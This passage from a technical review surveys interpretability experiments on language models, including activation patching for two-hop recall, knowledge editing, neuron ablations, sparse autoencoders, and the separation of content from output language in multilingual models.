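This sequence causes a problem for the two-hop question. Because of the causal mask, the state at "mother" is the same whether or not "spouse" follows, so the model prepares "Maria" there as if it were the final answer. This would explain why Llama 2 7B so often favoured the bridge in the questions about people. In another 5.3% of those questions, it skipped the first relation, which in this example would mean naming Mozart's own spouse, Constanze.

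Oddly, the failures depend more on the position of the bridge than the correct answers do. In activation patching, the first relation accounted for 5.4% of the importance when Llama 2 7B wrongly named the bridge and 1.7% when it answered correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 18.0% and 5.0%. The late copy of "Maria" mostly strengthens "Maria" itself.

The low figures for correct answers fit poorly with a strict hop-by-hop account. Yu and colleagues suggest that in those cases the last token mainly receives Mozart's own attributes, which may activate what the model has stored about his mother, his spouse and his mother's spouse. Some correct answers could then be closer to a direct association than to two lookups in a row.

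### Building a route back down

Back-patching needs an experimenter to choose the layers for each question. Yu and colleagues trained a module, *back attention*, to do the job automatically. The model first runs normally, and the module then lets a low layer attend to hidden states from higher layers:

B = softmax(h_low W_Q (h_high W_K)ᵀ / √d) h_high W_V W_O

In ordinary attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same layer. Here the queries come from the low layer, and the keys and values come from the layers above it. The model adds B to the input of the low layer and runs the layers again. Yu and colleagues trained the module at each layer of Llama 7B in turn, with the rest of the model frozen. It worked best at layer 6, so they used that layer in later tests.

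Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 3.9% to 34.6% in Qwen2.5 14B, with similar gains in three other models. In the Mozart example, the module at the last token mostly attended to the word "mother" at layers 27 to 30. The stranded information should be there according to the theory, but this is only one example.

The same trained weights have to work for every question, so these gains can't come from picking the best pair of layers each time. But the comparison is between a model with a module trained on the task and the original model, which had no training on it. Training alone could teach a model which kind of answer to give, for instance to stop answering with the bridge. A fair test would give an ordinary module of the same size the same training, without access to higher layers.

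A smaller experiment with addition does have matched training. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8%, a two-layer one 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%. Back attention runs the single layer twice, which may explain why it performs about as well as the two-layer model.

Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, avoid the second run by sending information down to the *next* token. The hidden state of a high layer s at token i − 1 goes through a trained matrix D, and the model adds the result at a lower layer l of token i:

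hₗ⁽ⁱ⁾ = Layerₗ(…) + α D(hₛ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾)

Turbo Connection creates no circular dependency, because the high layers have finished with token i − 1 by the time the model processes token i. If a connection runs from the top layer to the bottom, the longest possible chain of computation over k tokens grows from L layers to kL. Looped transformers also add depth, but by repeating layers for each token. With Turbo Connection, the model can no longer process all tokens of a prompt at once. To reduce the slowdown, Tang and Lu usually send each state four tokens ahead and process four tokens together, but training on one task was still almost five times slower per step.

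Their baselines are much better matched, with the same fine-tuning data and a similar number of trained parameters. On the parity task, which asks whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s, Qwen 3 1.7B went from 53.8%, barely above chance, to 100%. It also improved from 36.1% to 45.8% on multi-step arithmetic, and from 15.9% to 20.3% on school mathematics problems answered without written steps. Llama 3.1 8B gained less than one point on the school mathematics problems.

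These results support the general claim that limited serial depth restricts what models can work out without writing out intermediate steps. They are weaker evidence about factual recall, because none of the three tasks requires the model to recall one fact and then look up another. Also, in the Imagine question, the last token comes immediately after the song title, so a connection that skips four tokens ahead would miss it.

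### Edited facts that don't carry over

Knowledge editing is another way to intervene on the path. The experimenter changes the model's weights, rather than a hidden state for one prompt, so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question. If the model uses the same stored fact to answer multi-hop questions, those answers should change as well.

Editing a fact in a model often doesn't change its answers to multi-hop questions that depend on that fact. Yao and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes the citizenship of the baseball player Eddie Mathews from the United States to the United Kingdom. The edited model gives the new country when asked directly but still answers "Washington D.C." when asked for the capital of his country.

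The table compares editing methods on versions of MQuAKE, a multi-hop dataset originally built to test edits, which Liu and colleagues also used. ROME changes an MLP in the early layers, and WISE changes the later layers. CaKE comes from Yao and colleagues. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) is the source of MCircKE and of the figures for GPT-2 XL and Qwen.

| Model and method | Single facts | Multi-hop questions |
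|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before editing | 79.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, WISE | 38.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, CaKE | 76.7% | 40.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, MCircKE | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 85.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CaKE | 84.5% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MCircKE | 87.9% | 46.2% |

The ordering constraint can explain why an edited model sometimes gives the old answer to a multi-hop question. Suppose an edit changes Japan's official language to Korean, and the question asks for the official language of the country where a certain person was born. That country is Japan, but the prompt doesn't name it. On the standard account, information about Japan reaches the last token only in the middle layers, above the MLP that ROME edited, so the model never applies the edited weights to Japan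 at that token. If the model still answers "Japanese", it must be retrieving the fact from weights the edit didn't change, presumably a second copy in higher layers.

IFMET provides some support for this idea. According to Zhao and colleagues, it edits shallow layers for facts about entities named in the prompt and deep layers for facts about entities the model has to infer. When Yao and colleagues reimplemented it on Llama 3 8B, its multi-hop accuracy was 6, 21 and 38 points higher than ROME's on the three versions of the dataset.

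WISE has the opposite problem. In a test with the Japanese example, the new answer suddenly rose in rank at layer 29 of 32. That is early enough to answer a direct question, but if an edited bridge entity appears that late, almost no layers remain for another hop.

The Eddie Mathews example needs another explanation if the edit is in the early layers. His name is in the prompt, so the edited weights process it, and the new bridge should be available in time. Perhaps the edit makes the model output "United Kingdom" without producing the internal form that later layers use to look up facts about the country. Balesni and colleagues suspected something similar when models learned two invented facts but couldn't combine them.

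CaKE tries to fix this by training the model to use the new fact in artificial prompts. One example assigns Japan the colour green, then asks for the capital of the green country. The gains are large on Llama and GPT-2, but they don't necessarily show that the model processes the new fact through the old pathway. Llama 3 8B answered only 27.0% of multi-hop questions correctly before any edit, so most of the gap between single facts and multi-hop questions already existed. CaKE more than doubled that score, which suggests that its training also makes the model better at multi-hop questions in general. On Qwen2.5 7B, CaKE did worse than plain ROME.

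Zhao and colleagues instead looked for the components required to answer multi-hop questions in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model. They corrupted the subject in 100 questions and restored the output of one attention head at a time. Of the 54 heads with a noticeable effect, 14 mainly helped recover the bridge, 9 mainly helped recover the final answer, and 31 helped with both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge heads and 31 for the answer heads.

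The bridge scores come from prompts that ask only for the first hop, so a head at layer 23 may just help output the answer to such a prompt. Although the result looks like the order of the two hops, it therefore doesn't show that the model resolves the bridge at layer 23 during a two-hop question. It also doesn't contradict the much earlier layers that Biran and colleagues found.

MCircKE edits only the components that this type of analysis identifies on the multi-hop version of the question. On 1,000 edits in GPT-2 Large, it reached 67.7% on multi-hop questions, compared with 39.3% for updating the whole network and 26.0% for updating only the MLPs. The MLP-only update could change every MLP, including those in high layers, so a missing second copy of the fact can't fully explain the failures. The attention heads that move information between positions seem to need adjusting too. Editing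 an equal number of randomly chosen connections worked badly, but this is a weak control because the model then often failed to learn even the edited fact.

### How many neurons it takes

Interventions on single neurons seem to give a more exact picture. Yavuz starts from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The model Qwen3 32B answered "Scar" to a two-hop riddle about *The Lion King*. After Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", the bridge. Removing 18 random neurons made little difference. So the group matters, but this test doesn't show whether removing four of its neurons would have been enough, or whether removing a different group could have had the same effect.

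Yavuz tested this on 20 two-hop questions in three smaller models: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each model answered only 10 or 11 questions correctly and confidently enough to be usable, which gave 32 cases in total. For each case, he picked 12 MLP neurons at the last token and overwrote their activations with those from the first-hop question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the bridge in 28 of the 32 cases, while overwriting random neurons never did.

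Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so he tried them all. The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. On the Lion King question, it had four in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

The groups often weren't unique either. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for a slight preference after seeing some of the data. The counts cover only the 12 selected neurons, so the rest of the network may contain other such subsets.

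Rewording a question barely changed which subsets of neurons had the largest effects, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. But on a different two-hop question, the same neurons typically shifted the balance between answer and bridge by only 9 to 18% of the original margin, compared with more than 150% on their own question. They therefore don't appear to be a general mechanism for the second hop.

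The neurons may not specifically represent the bridge either. Overwriting them with activations from an unrelated two-hop question also removed about 85 to 92% of the model's margin in favor of the right answer. Part of the switch from "Scar" to "Simba" therefore comes from disrupting "Scar", which leaves the bridge, the runner-up, as the top answer, much as in the Mozart failures.

A separate test on Qwen3 0.6B shows how easily this type of evidence can mislead. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect, and the result held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The model needed these neurons to answer, but their activations were nearly the same for every city and carried no detectable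 information about which one was right.

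## Interventions that separate content from output language

A prompt that asks for the Chinese translation of "fleur" determines both the meaning and the language of the next word. If a hidden state represents these separately, an experimenter should be able to replace one without changing the other, making the model write the Chinese word for "lemon" or the Italian word for "flower". If the two are entangled, changing the language should also damage the meaning.

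### Swapping a word and its language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran pairs of translation prompts through Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model. Each prompt gave five example translations and a new word to translate. In one pair, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian ("libro") in the source prompt, and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese (柠檬) in the target prompt. The team copied the hidden state at the source prompt's last token to the target prompt's last token, one layer at a time. They measured the probability of each word in each output language, averaged over 200 pairs.

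The result depended on the layer:

- At layers 0 to 11, the swap made no difference, and the model still answered 柠檬.
- At layers 12 to 16, the model answered "limone", which is "lemon" in Italian.
- At later layers, it answered "libro".

The last token therefore seems to hold the output language from about layer 12 and the meaning from about layer 16. Between those layers, the swap changes the output language but not the meaning.

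The Chinese word for "book" never appeared. This would make sense if the model represents the output language before the concept, because any state late enough to contain "book" would also contain the requirement to answer in Italian. To get the missing combination, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word being translated. They replaced that token's states at a chosen layer and all the layers above it, since information about the word seems to reach the last token of the prompt over several layers. When the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", so the patch changed the concept but kept the output language.

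The two experiments also show why patching one position reveals where information is available, but not where the network computed it. The meaning appears at the last token around layer 16, but the second experiment shows that a usable form of it is already present at the word itself by layer 15. Attention then carries it to the last token.

### One concept from several languages

These swaps are compatible with two accounts. In one, the model represents the concept separately from the language, and the last layers turn it into a Chinese word. In the other, the concept is always tied to a language, and the model has a separate translation step for each pair of languages, such as German to Chinese.

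Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_ℓ. The average over k languages is then

(1/k) Σ (z_C + z_ℓᵢ) = z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓᵢ

Averaging representations of the same concept across languages should preserve the concept and weaken the language-specific parts if the two are separable. If they are entangled, the model should be unable to use the average for translation.

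Dumas and colleagues took the states for "book" from five prompts with different input and output languages, averaged them, and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the right Chinese word rose. Averaging over five prompts in the same pair of languages gave no such gain, so averaging alone doesn't explain the increase. They suggest that some words lead to the right concept more reliably in one language than in another, and that the average works like a majority vote. Inserting the averaged concept also worked in all five other models they tested this way, including Aya 23 8B and Llama 2 70B.

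One weakness is that Chinese was both the target language and one of the five input languages, so a fifth of the average came from the word the model had to produce. A further test avoids this problem by taking averaged concepts from source prompts with no English in them and inserting them into a prompt that asks for an English definition. The resulting definitions were about as close to reference definitions as those the model wrote when given the word directly, and sometimes closer.

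The averaging test is good evidence that languages share a representation of simple concepts, but it doesn't show that this representation is neutral between languages. If the states for German "Buch" and Russian "книга" both contained something close to the English word "book", averaging would preserve that part just as well. The test also used easy words, drawn from a list of 200 that can be illustrated with a picture. Dumas and colleagues point out that they didn't test concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

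The layers at which only the language changes are also less distinct in some models. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B produced "limone" less often, which suggests that language and concept reach the last token closer to the same time.

### The order in factual questions

Recalling a fact also involves the relation. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) copied last-token states from English questions into questions in other languages. They used two decoder-only multilingual models, XGLM and EuroLLM, and mT5, which reads the prompt with a separate encoder.

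Copying the last-token state from "France's capital is" into the Spanish question about the official language of France often made XGLM and EuroLLM answer "París" if the patch was in the middle layers. The patch had transferred the relation from the English prompt, but not the output language. Copying the same state into the Spanish question about the capital of *Germany* at somewhat later layers often produced the English "Berlin". By then, the state also carried the output language but not yet the answer, which the model still had to extract from the word for Germany. In these two models, the last token therefore receives the relation first, then the output language, and then the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same time.

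Dumas and colleagues found the language first and Fierro and colleagues found the relation first, but these orders seem to conflict less than both teams say. In both experiments, the output language reaches the last token before the answer does. The relation arrives even earlier in Fierro and colleagues' experiment, but the translation task used by Dumas and colleagues has nothing that corresponds to it, because the relation is always "translate this".

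A bigger limitation is that every donated state in the factual experiment came from English, so the result could reflect how models handle output languages in general or something particular to English.

### A good translation and a bad one

Qian and Scherrer designed their experiment to separate those possibilities. They took passages available in many languages and looked for ones that a model translates well for one language pair and badly for another. For example, Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, might translate a passage well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to English. The researchers then copied hidden states from the successful run into the failing one.

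The experiment used 22 pairs of translation directions. In seven pairs, both directions have the same target language, so a patch can improve the content but can't change the output language. In nine, the two directions share a source language but have different targets, as with English to Norwegian Nynorsk and English to Swedish. In the other six, both source and target differ, as with Kashmiri to Chinese and Hindi to English.

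Every prompt contains five example translations and ends with the name of the target language and a colon. The patch replaces the state at that colon in one layer while the model produces the first token of its translation. The model then generates the rest of the translation without further patching.

If a patch improves the output, the donated state may have supplied the content of the passage, the output language, or a general signal for how to do the task. Qian and Scherrer compared four kinds of donor to distinguish these possibilities.

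| Donor | What enters the failing run | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The state from the successful run on the same passage | The right content, the language and general task signals |
| Shuffled | The state from a successful run on a different passage | The language and task signals, with the wrong content |
| Mean | The average of all successful states, scaled to a normal length | The language and task signals, with no particular content |
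| Mean difference | The failing run's own state plus a fixed vector | The language and task signals, while keeping the state's own content |

The first three donors replace the state. The last adds the average successful state minus the average failing state:

h ← h + (h̄_success − h̄_failure)

If the matched donor does better than the shuffled one, the difference must come from the passage. If all four do equally well, content has no effect, and adding one fixed direction, the mean difference, is enough.

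### English first, then content

The first effect appears in the six pairs where the successful direction has English as its target and the failing one doesn't. Qian and Scherrer measured how much closer each patch moved the output to the correct English translation, using chrF++, a score out of 100 for overlap in characters and words.

| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
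| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

The share of outputs in English jumps at the same depth for all four donors, reaching 68 to 94% depending on the pair. A state from an unrelated passage works as well as one from the right passage, so the patch at this depth transfers the output language but not the passage's content.

Content starts to matter one layer later, at layer 17, where the matched donor reached a gain of 36.1 while the shuffled one stayed at 31.8. Pairs that share a target language give a cleaner test, since a language switch can't inflate the score. In these pairs, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor made it worse by 2.35 because the wrong passage's content now reaches the output. The gap between the two donors was 4.43 points at this layer, compared with 0.43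 at layer 16.

A reading test also supports the view that content is carried at this layer. Qian and Scherrer chose multiple-choice questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another, then patched the state just before the answer. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, which is about chance for four options.

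This jump is much larger than the gain in translation, but "content" has a narrower meaning here. The model only has to output A, B, C or D, so the matched state at layer 17 may carry little more than the right letter. The letters are also the same in every language, so the test can confirm when content appears but not that the model switches to English first.

### The target language comes last

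When patching switches the output to a language other than English, the switch usually comes at layers 22 to 24, but patching often fails to switch the language at all. Patching from a Chinese-target run into a Khmer-target run switched at most 44% of outputs to Chinese. For closely related languages, the figures were 12% for Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% for Ukrainian to Russian, so the layer estimates for these pairs are based on a small minority of outputs.

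The logit lens points to a similar layer without any intervention. When Gemma translates from English to Russian, Cyrillic tokens have at most 10% of the probability up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33.

The low rate for related languages may come from the design of the patch. It affects only the first token of the output, and the model can still use the name of the target language in the prompt when it generates later tokens. A translation that begins with an English word will tend to continue in English. But many Swedish and Norwegian sentences could begin with the same token, so the model may still continue in Norwegian after it.

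The same order appeared in two other models. The table gives the layer at which each effect begins, with the relative depth (layer number divided by total layers) in brackets. The last row is based on the two pairs of closely related languages.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | 16 (0.47) | 18 (0.56) | 13 (0.41) |
| Content | 17 (0.50) | 19 (0.59) | 14 (0.44) |
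| Specific target language | 24 (0.71) | 28 (0.88) | 24 (0.75) |

The order of the two stages is more consistent across models than the layers at which they occur. The steps are also more gradual in Llama, where the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13. At layer 13, the matched donor is already ahead of the shuffled one by 0.74 points out of a total effect of 46.6, so the two stages overlap slightly. In Gemma and Qwen, the two donors were statistically indistinguishable at the layer of the switch.

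### Whether English is a default

The patches show that a request for English takes effect at the last token several layers earlier than a request for Russian or Chinese. Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as a default, meaning that the model favors English in the middle layers and settles on the requested language later. The patches alone don't establish this, because in the six pairs that showed the switch, every donated state came from a prompt that asked for English. A default present in both runs would also cancel out when the experimenters subtract one average from the other, so the vector they found must reflect something stronger in the English prompts than in the others.

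Qian and Scherrer extend the early group beyond English to other Latin-script languages with plenty of training text. This may be why the language switched so early in Dumas and colleagues' experiment, where the donated state called for Italian.

Removing the language signal gives better evidence for a default than replacing it. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that set the output language and those that preserve the meaning. They gave models prompts whose example translations were either correct but in a mixture of wrong languages, or in the right language but unrelated to the original sentences. They then restored one head at a time to its average output on prompts with correct translations in the right language, and measured how much more probable the correct next token became.

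Fewer than 1% of heads made a marked difference in either test, and the two groups were mostly separate. Setting the top 1% of language heads in Gemma 3 12B to zero left the model unable to translate from English into the requested language, and it mixed several languages in one sentence. When translating into English, it still wrote English. Removing the same number of random heads had no comparable effect. English therefore seems to be the model's default, in the sense that the model writes English when the instruction about language is missing.

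The heads can also induce translation. Lasnier and colleagues gave the model only a sentence, with no instruction or examples, and added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads in each group. The model translated the sentence about as well as it did with explicit instructions. Adding the outputs of only one group gave poor results. The meaning vectors were largely interchangeable between language pairs, while the language vectors determined the output language. This is a second way to separate content from output language, and it works on whole sentences.

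Attention heads also give some idea of where the last token's information comes from. For English to French in Gemma 3 4B, the two most important language heads are in layers 17 and 24, close to where Qian and Scherrer found the early and late language effects in the same model. Since attention heads read from other positions, some of the language signal may come from the example translations or the name of the target language earlier in the prompt. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that a patch at the final colon can detect this signal only after it reaches that position.

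### Sparse autoencoders

The mean-difference patch shows that one fixed direction in the hidden state is enough to switch Gemma to English. Breaking that direction into interpretable parts would be more informative. Individual neurons are poor candidates for these parts because one neuron often represents several unrelated features. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) attributes this to the network having more features to represent than neurons.

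A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to get around this. Its encoder converts a hidden state h into a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Its decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from those numbers:

ĥ = Σ_f a_f d_f + b_dec

Each d_f is a fixed direction, called a feature, and a_f is how active that feature is. The function σ sets weak activations to zero, so each state has to be rebuilt from a few features in a very large dictionary. For Gemma, Qian and Scherrer used ready-made autoencoders with about 262,000 features, of which 100 to 150 were active at a time. Researchers can look at the texts that activate a feature most and guess what it represents. They can also strengthen a feature by adding d_f to a hidden state, or weaken it by subtracting d_f.

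The autoencoder never rebuilds the state perfectly, and experiments on its features cannot test the part it misses. The error was 4 to 10% of the state's length on Gemma, 27 to 55% on Qwen, and 45 to 74% on Llama. The error on Llama is too large to support any conclusion from its features.

### One direction, many features

Qian and Scherrer tried to rebuild the English direction from the 50 features that best distinguished the two runs. They recovered 80% of it at layer 13, 48% at layer 15, 54% at layer 16 and 76% at layer 17. The direction is hardest to describe with a few features in the same layers where it switches the language. Using 100 features instead of 50 raised the figure at layer 15 only to 54%.

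Adjusting features alone did not switch the output language to English. Turning down the features associated with the failing direction, turning up those associated with English, or doing both left the share of English outputs at its usual 0 to 5%, while the matched, mean and mean-difference donors raised it to 76 to 97%. Using more features or making the adjustment four times as strong didn't help.

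A signal can be a single direction without being made of only a few features, because one vector can combine small amounts of hundreds of dictionary features. Adding the whole vector can switch the output language even if adding a handful of those features has almost no effect.

The blend may reflect the dictionary more than the model. A different autoencoder might have a single feature for the same signal. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English text represent other languages poorly and make steering the output language unreliable. If English is nearly constant in the training text, the autoencoder could also absorb it into the fixed term b_dec instead of learning a feature for it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), by contrast, reports language-specific features, mainly in the middle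 to late layers, that influence a model's output. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) adds such features to the hidden states to strengthen the target language. The negative result in Gemma therefore covers only one signal, at one position, with one family of autoencoders.

Closely related languages show the reverse pattern. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features are enough to rebuild 91 to 95% of the direction that separates Nynorsk from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian, but changing those features didn't switch the output language. This failure isn't evidence against the features, because replacing the entire state with the matched donor switched only 6 to 7% of outputs at these layers, compared with 0 to 3% without a patch. With the same related languages but English as the target, full replacement switched 76% of outputs at layer 24, so that layer isn't too late to change the language.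 The distinction between the related languages is easy to read from the last token's state, but the output apparently doesn't depend much on the copy of that information there.

The features were more useful for checking when content arrives. Qian and Scherrer divided each successful state into features that were active for nearly every passage and features specific to that passage, then removed the specific ones before patching. Compared with patching the complete state, this improved the result by 4.60 points at layer 16, but worsened it by 3.58 points at layer 17 and 18.48 points at layer 28. Removing the same amount of activity from random features did more damage at every layer, so the effect depends on which features are removed. This agrees with the donor experiment, since passage-specific information lowers the result at layer 16 and improves it from layer 17.

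### Transfer neurons

Hidden states for different languages start apart, come together in the middle layers and separate again near the end. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) propose that a small number of MLP neurons cause this movement. They studied Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, each with 32 layers, in Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian.

Their method uses the fact that an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

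MLP(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

Here αᵢ is how active neuron i is, and vᵢ is the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. For each language and layer, Tezuka and Inoue averaged the hidden states of 1,000 sentences to get a centre for that language. They also computed a shared centre by averaging the states of English sentences and their translations. A neuron's score is how much its contribution alone moves the state h, taken just before the MLP, towards a chosen centre C:

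score(i) = average over sentences of [cos(h + αᵢvᵢ, C) − cos(h, C)]

The search covered layers 1 to 20 for Type-1 neurons, which move a state towards the shared centre, and layers 21 to 32 for Type-2 neurons, which move a state towards the centre for a particular language. Most of the Type-2 neurons were in the final layer, where the states for different languages separate most.

The team then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of one type, about 0.2% of the neurons in the model. Normally, the middle-layer states of an English sentence and its translation are much more alike than those of two unrelated sentences. Zeroing the Type-1 neurons removed most of this difference in similarity, whereas zeroing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Zeroing the Type-2 neurons delayed the separation of the languages in the last layers.

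These results are good evidence that the neurons help move the states, but the claim that this movement is essential for answering questions has weaker support. Tezuka and Inoue tested that claim on factual questions that Llama 3 8B had answered fairly well, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct one.

| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
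| Score before | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without Type-1 neurons | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Dutch and Italian lost most of their score after the intervention, while Korean, which starts far from English, lost very little. If, as hypothesized, questions fail because the state can't reach the shared region, Dutch and Italian should have lost the least. Their states are already close to English in the first layers, and the intervention preserved the match between translations best in those languages.

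The method may select neurons with a large effect on the hidden state, so that removing 1,000 of them hurts the model for reasons unrelated to moving between languages. Random neurons are a weak control for this, because many of them contribute little to any given sentence. A stricter control would remove neurons that contribute just as much but push the state in a different direction. Running the same test on English questions would also help. English states need to move the least, so performance on English should drop little if the neurons only serve to transfer other languages.

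## Cross-lingual failures located by layer and repaired

A model may complete "The main religion in Thailand is" correctly in English but get the same prompt wrong in Japanese. It may have no stored fact that a Japanese prompt can reach, fail to start the lookup, find the answer but lose it before the output, or answer correctly but in English. These failures would arise at different depths, so a repair that works at one depth but not another is evidence about the path information takes through the model.

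### Failing before recall or after it

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, tested Llama 3.2 3B, a 28-layer model, on 477 facts in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The facts cover ten relations, such as a country's currency or a musician's instrument. The prompts contained no examples, and the model had to give the answer as the next token. It did so for 21.3% of the non-English prompts.

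When the model answered a Japanese prompt correctly, the logit lens at the last token showed the English answer first. The English answer began to rise around layer 10, was on average the top word at layer 21, and was replaced by the Japanese answer only in the last few layers. Lu and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by whether the correct English word was on top at layer 21. It was in 21.7% of them, so the model had apparently recalled the fact but failed to convert the answer into the prompt's language. They treat the other 78.3% as failures of recall.

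That split depends heavily on the choice of layer. By the paper's own counts, only 12% of the errors would be conversion failures at layer 20, but 51% would be at layer 26. Part of the increase is probably spurious, because the scoring accepts any token that forms part of the right answer, and a fragment of one or two letters can match by chance. About a quarter of the correct answers came without an English word at layer 21, so success doesn't require one.

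### A vector for each failure

Lu and colleagues first asked the model to translate answers directly, such as "mammal" into Spanish, and it was right 56.1% of the time. Activation patching showed that late-layer MLPs contributed most both to direct translation and to translation after recalling a fact, but the MLP activations in the two tasks had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5. The model therefore seems to have a better way of translating words than the one it uses after recalling a fact.

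To push it towards that route, they subtracted the average last-token state on recall prompts from the average on translation prompts:

Δ = h̄_translation − h̄_recall

They added this vector to the last token's state at layer 21. Averaged over the five languages, the model then turned 67.7% of correct English answers into correct final answers, up from 39.6%. The increase was largest in Chinese, where the rate had been zero.

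The second vector targets recall. According to Geva and colleagues, the relation reaches the last position before the answer does. At layer 16, the English relation word (such as "religion") was the lens's top token for 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. Putting five worked examples in the prompt narrowed this gap. To build the vector, Lu and colleagues averaged the last-token states from such prompts over all relations and languages. They then doubled it and added it at layer 3.

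| Correct answers | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |

The paper's headline gains are slightly smaller, at 37.6 points for the weakest language and 19.0 on average. Either way, the facts were mostly already in the model, because using the same vector for every question could not have supplied both the currency of Brazil and the language of the *Iliad*.

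The table gives less support to the diagnosis of the recall failures. If non-English prompts failed because they don't engage a route that English prompts do, the recall vector should have helped English little, but English gained 11 points while French gained nothing. The vector carries whatever prompts with worked examples have in common, presumably including a signal that a short factual answer comes next. The 2.4% score in Chinese suggests that the model often continues the sentence in some other way. The worked examples themselves did better than the vectors.

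A test on attention heads gives better support for a shared route. For each relation, Lu and colleagues removed the five heads that mattered most in English. Accuracy fell sharply on the non-English prompts that the model had answered correctly, but barely changed on those it had got wrong. After they added the recall vector, removing the heads lowered accuracy on those prompts too. So the vector does bring these heads into use, though it may also have other effects. The heads could still be working on a representation that isn't particularly English.

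Lu and colleagues also compared the vectors with having the model write out an English translation of the question, answer it in English, and translate the answer back. The vectors did better, partly because the written translations contained errors. In one case the model took a question about the language of Victor Hugo's novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* to be about the cathedral, and answered "Latin". Fine-tuning the whole model did better than the vectors overall.

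*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) also traces wrong answers to the switch to the target language in the late layers, but it corrects them with a linear shortcut that skips the final layers rather than redirecting them. If both methods help, the correct answer was probably available before those layers.

### Leaving the shared form

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, traced cross-lingual failures to the middle layers. They tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 on three multiple-choice benchmarks: Belebele (reading comprehension in 122 languages), mMMLU (general knowledge in 15) and mHellaSwag (common sense in 10).

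Their measure of consistency uses the whole ranking of the options. For each language l, they rank the options of every question by the probability the model gives them and string the ranks together into one long list k_l. Consistency is then the rank correlation between two lists:

consistency(l₁, l₂) = ρ(k_l₁, k_l₂)

A value of 1 means that the model ranks the options identically in both languages, even if it ranks the same wrong option first. To separate shared knowledge from shared error, Lim and colleagues also computed *positive transfer*, the share of questions answered correctly in l₁ that the model also answers correctly in l₂. Accuracy and consistency can differ widely, as with Qwen 2.5 3B, which averaged 52% accuracy on Belebele with a consistency of only 0.28.

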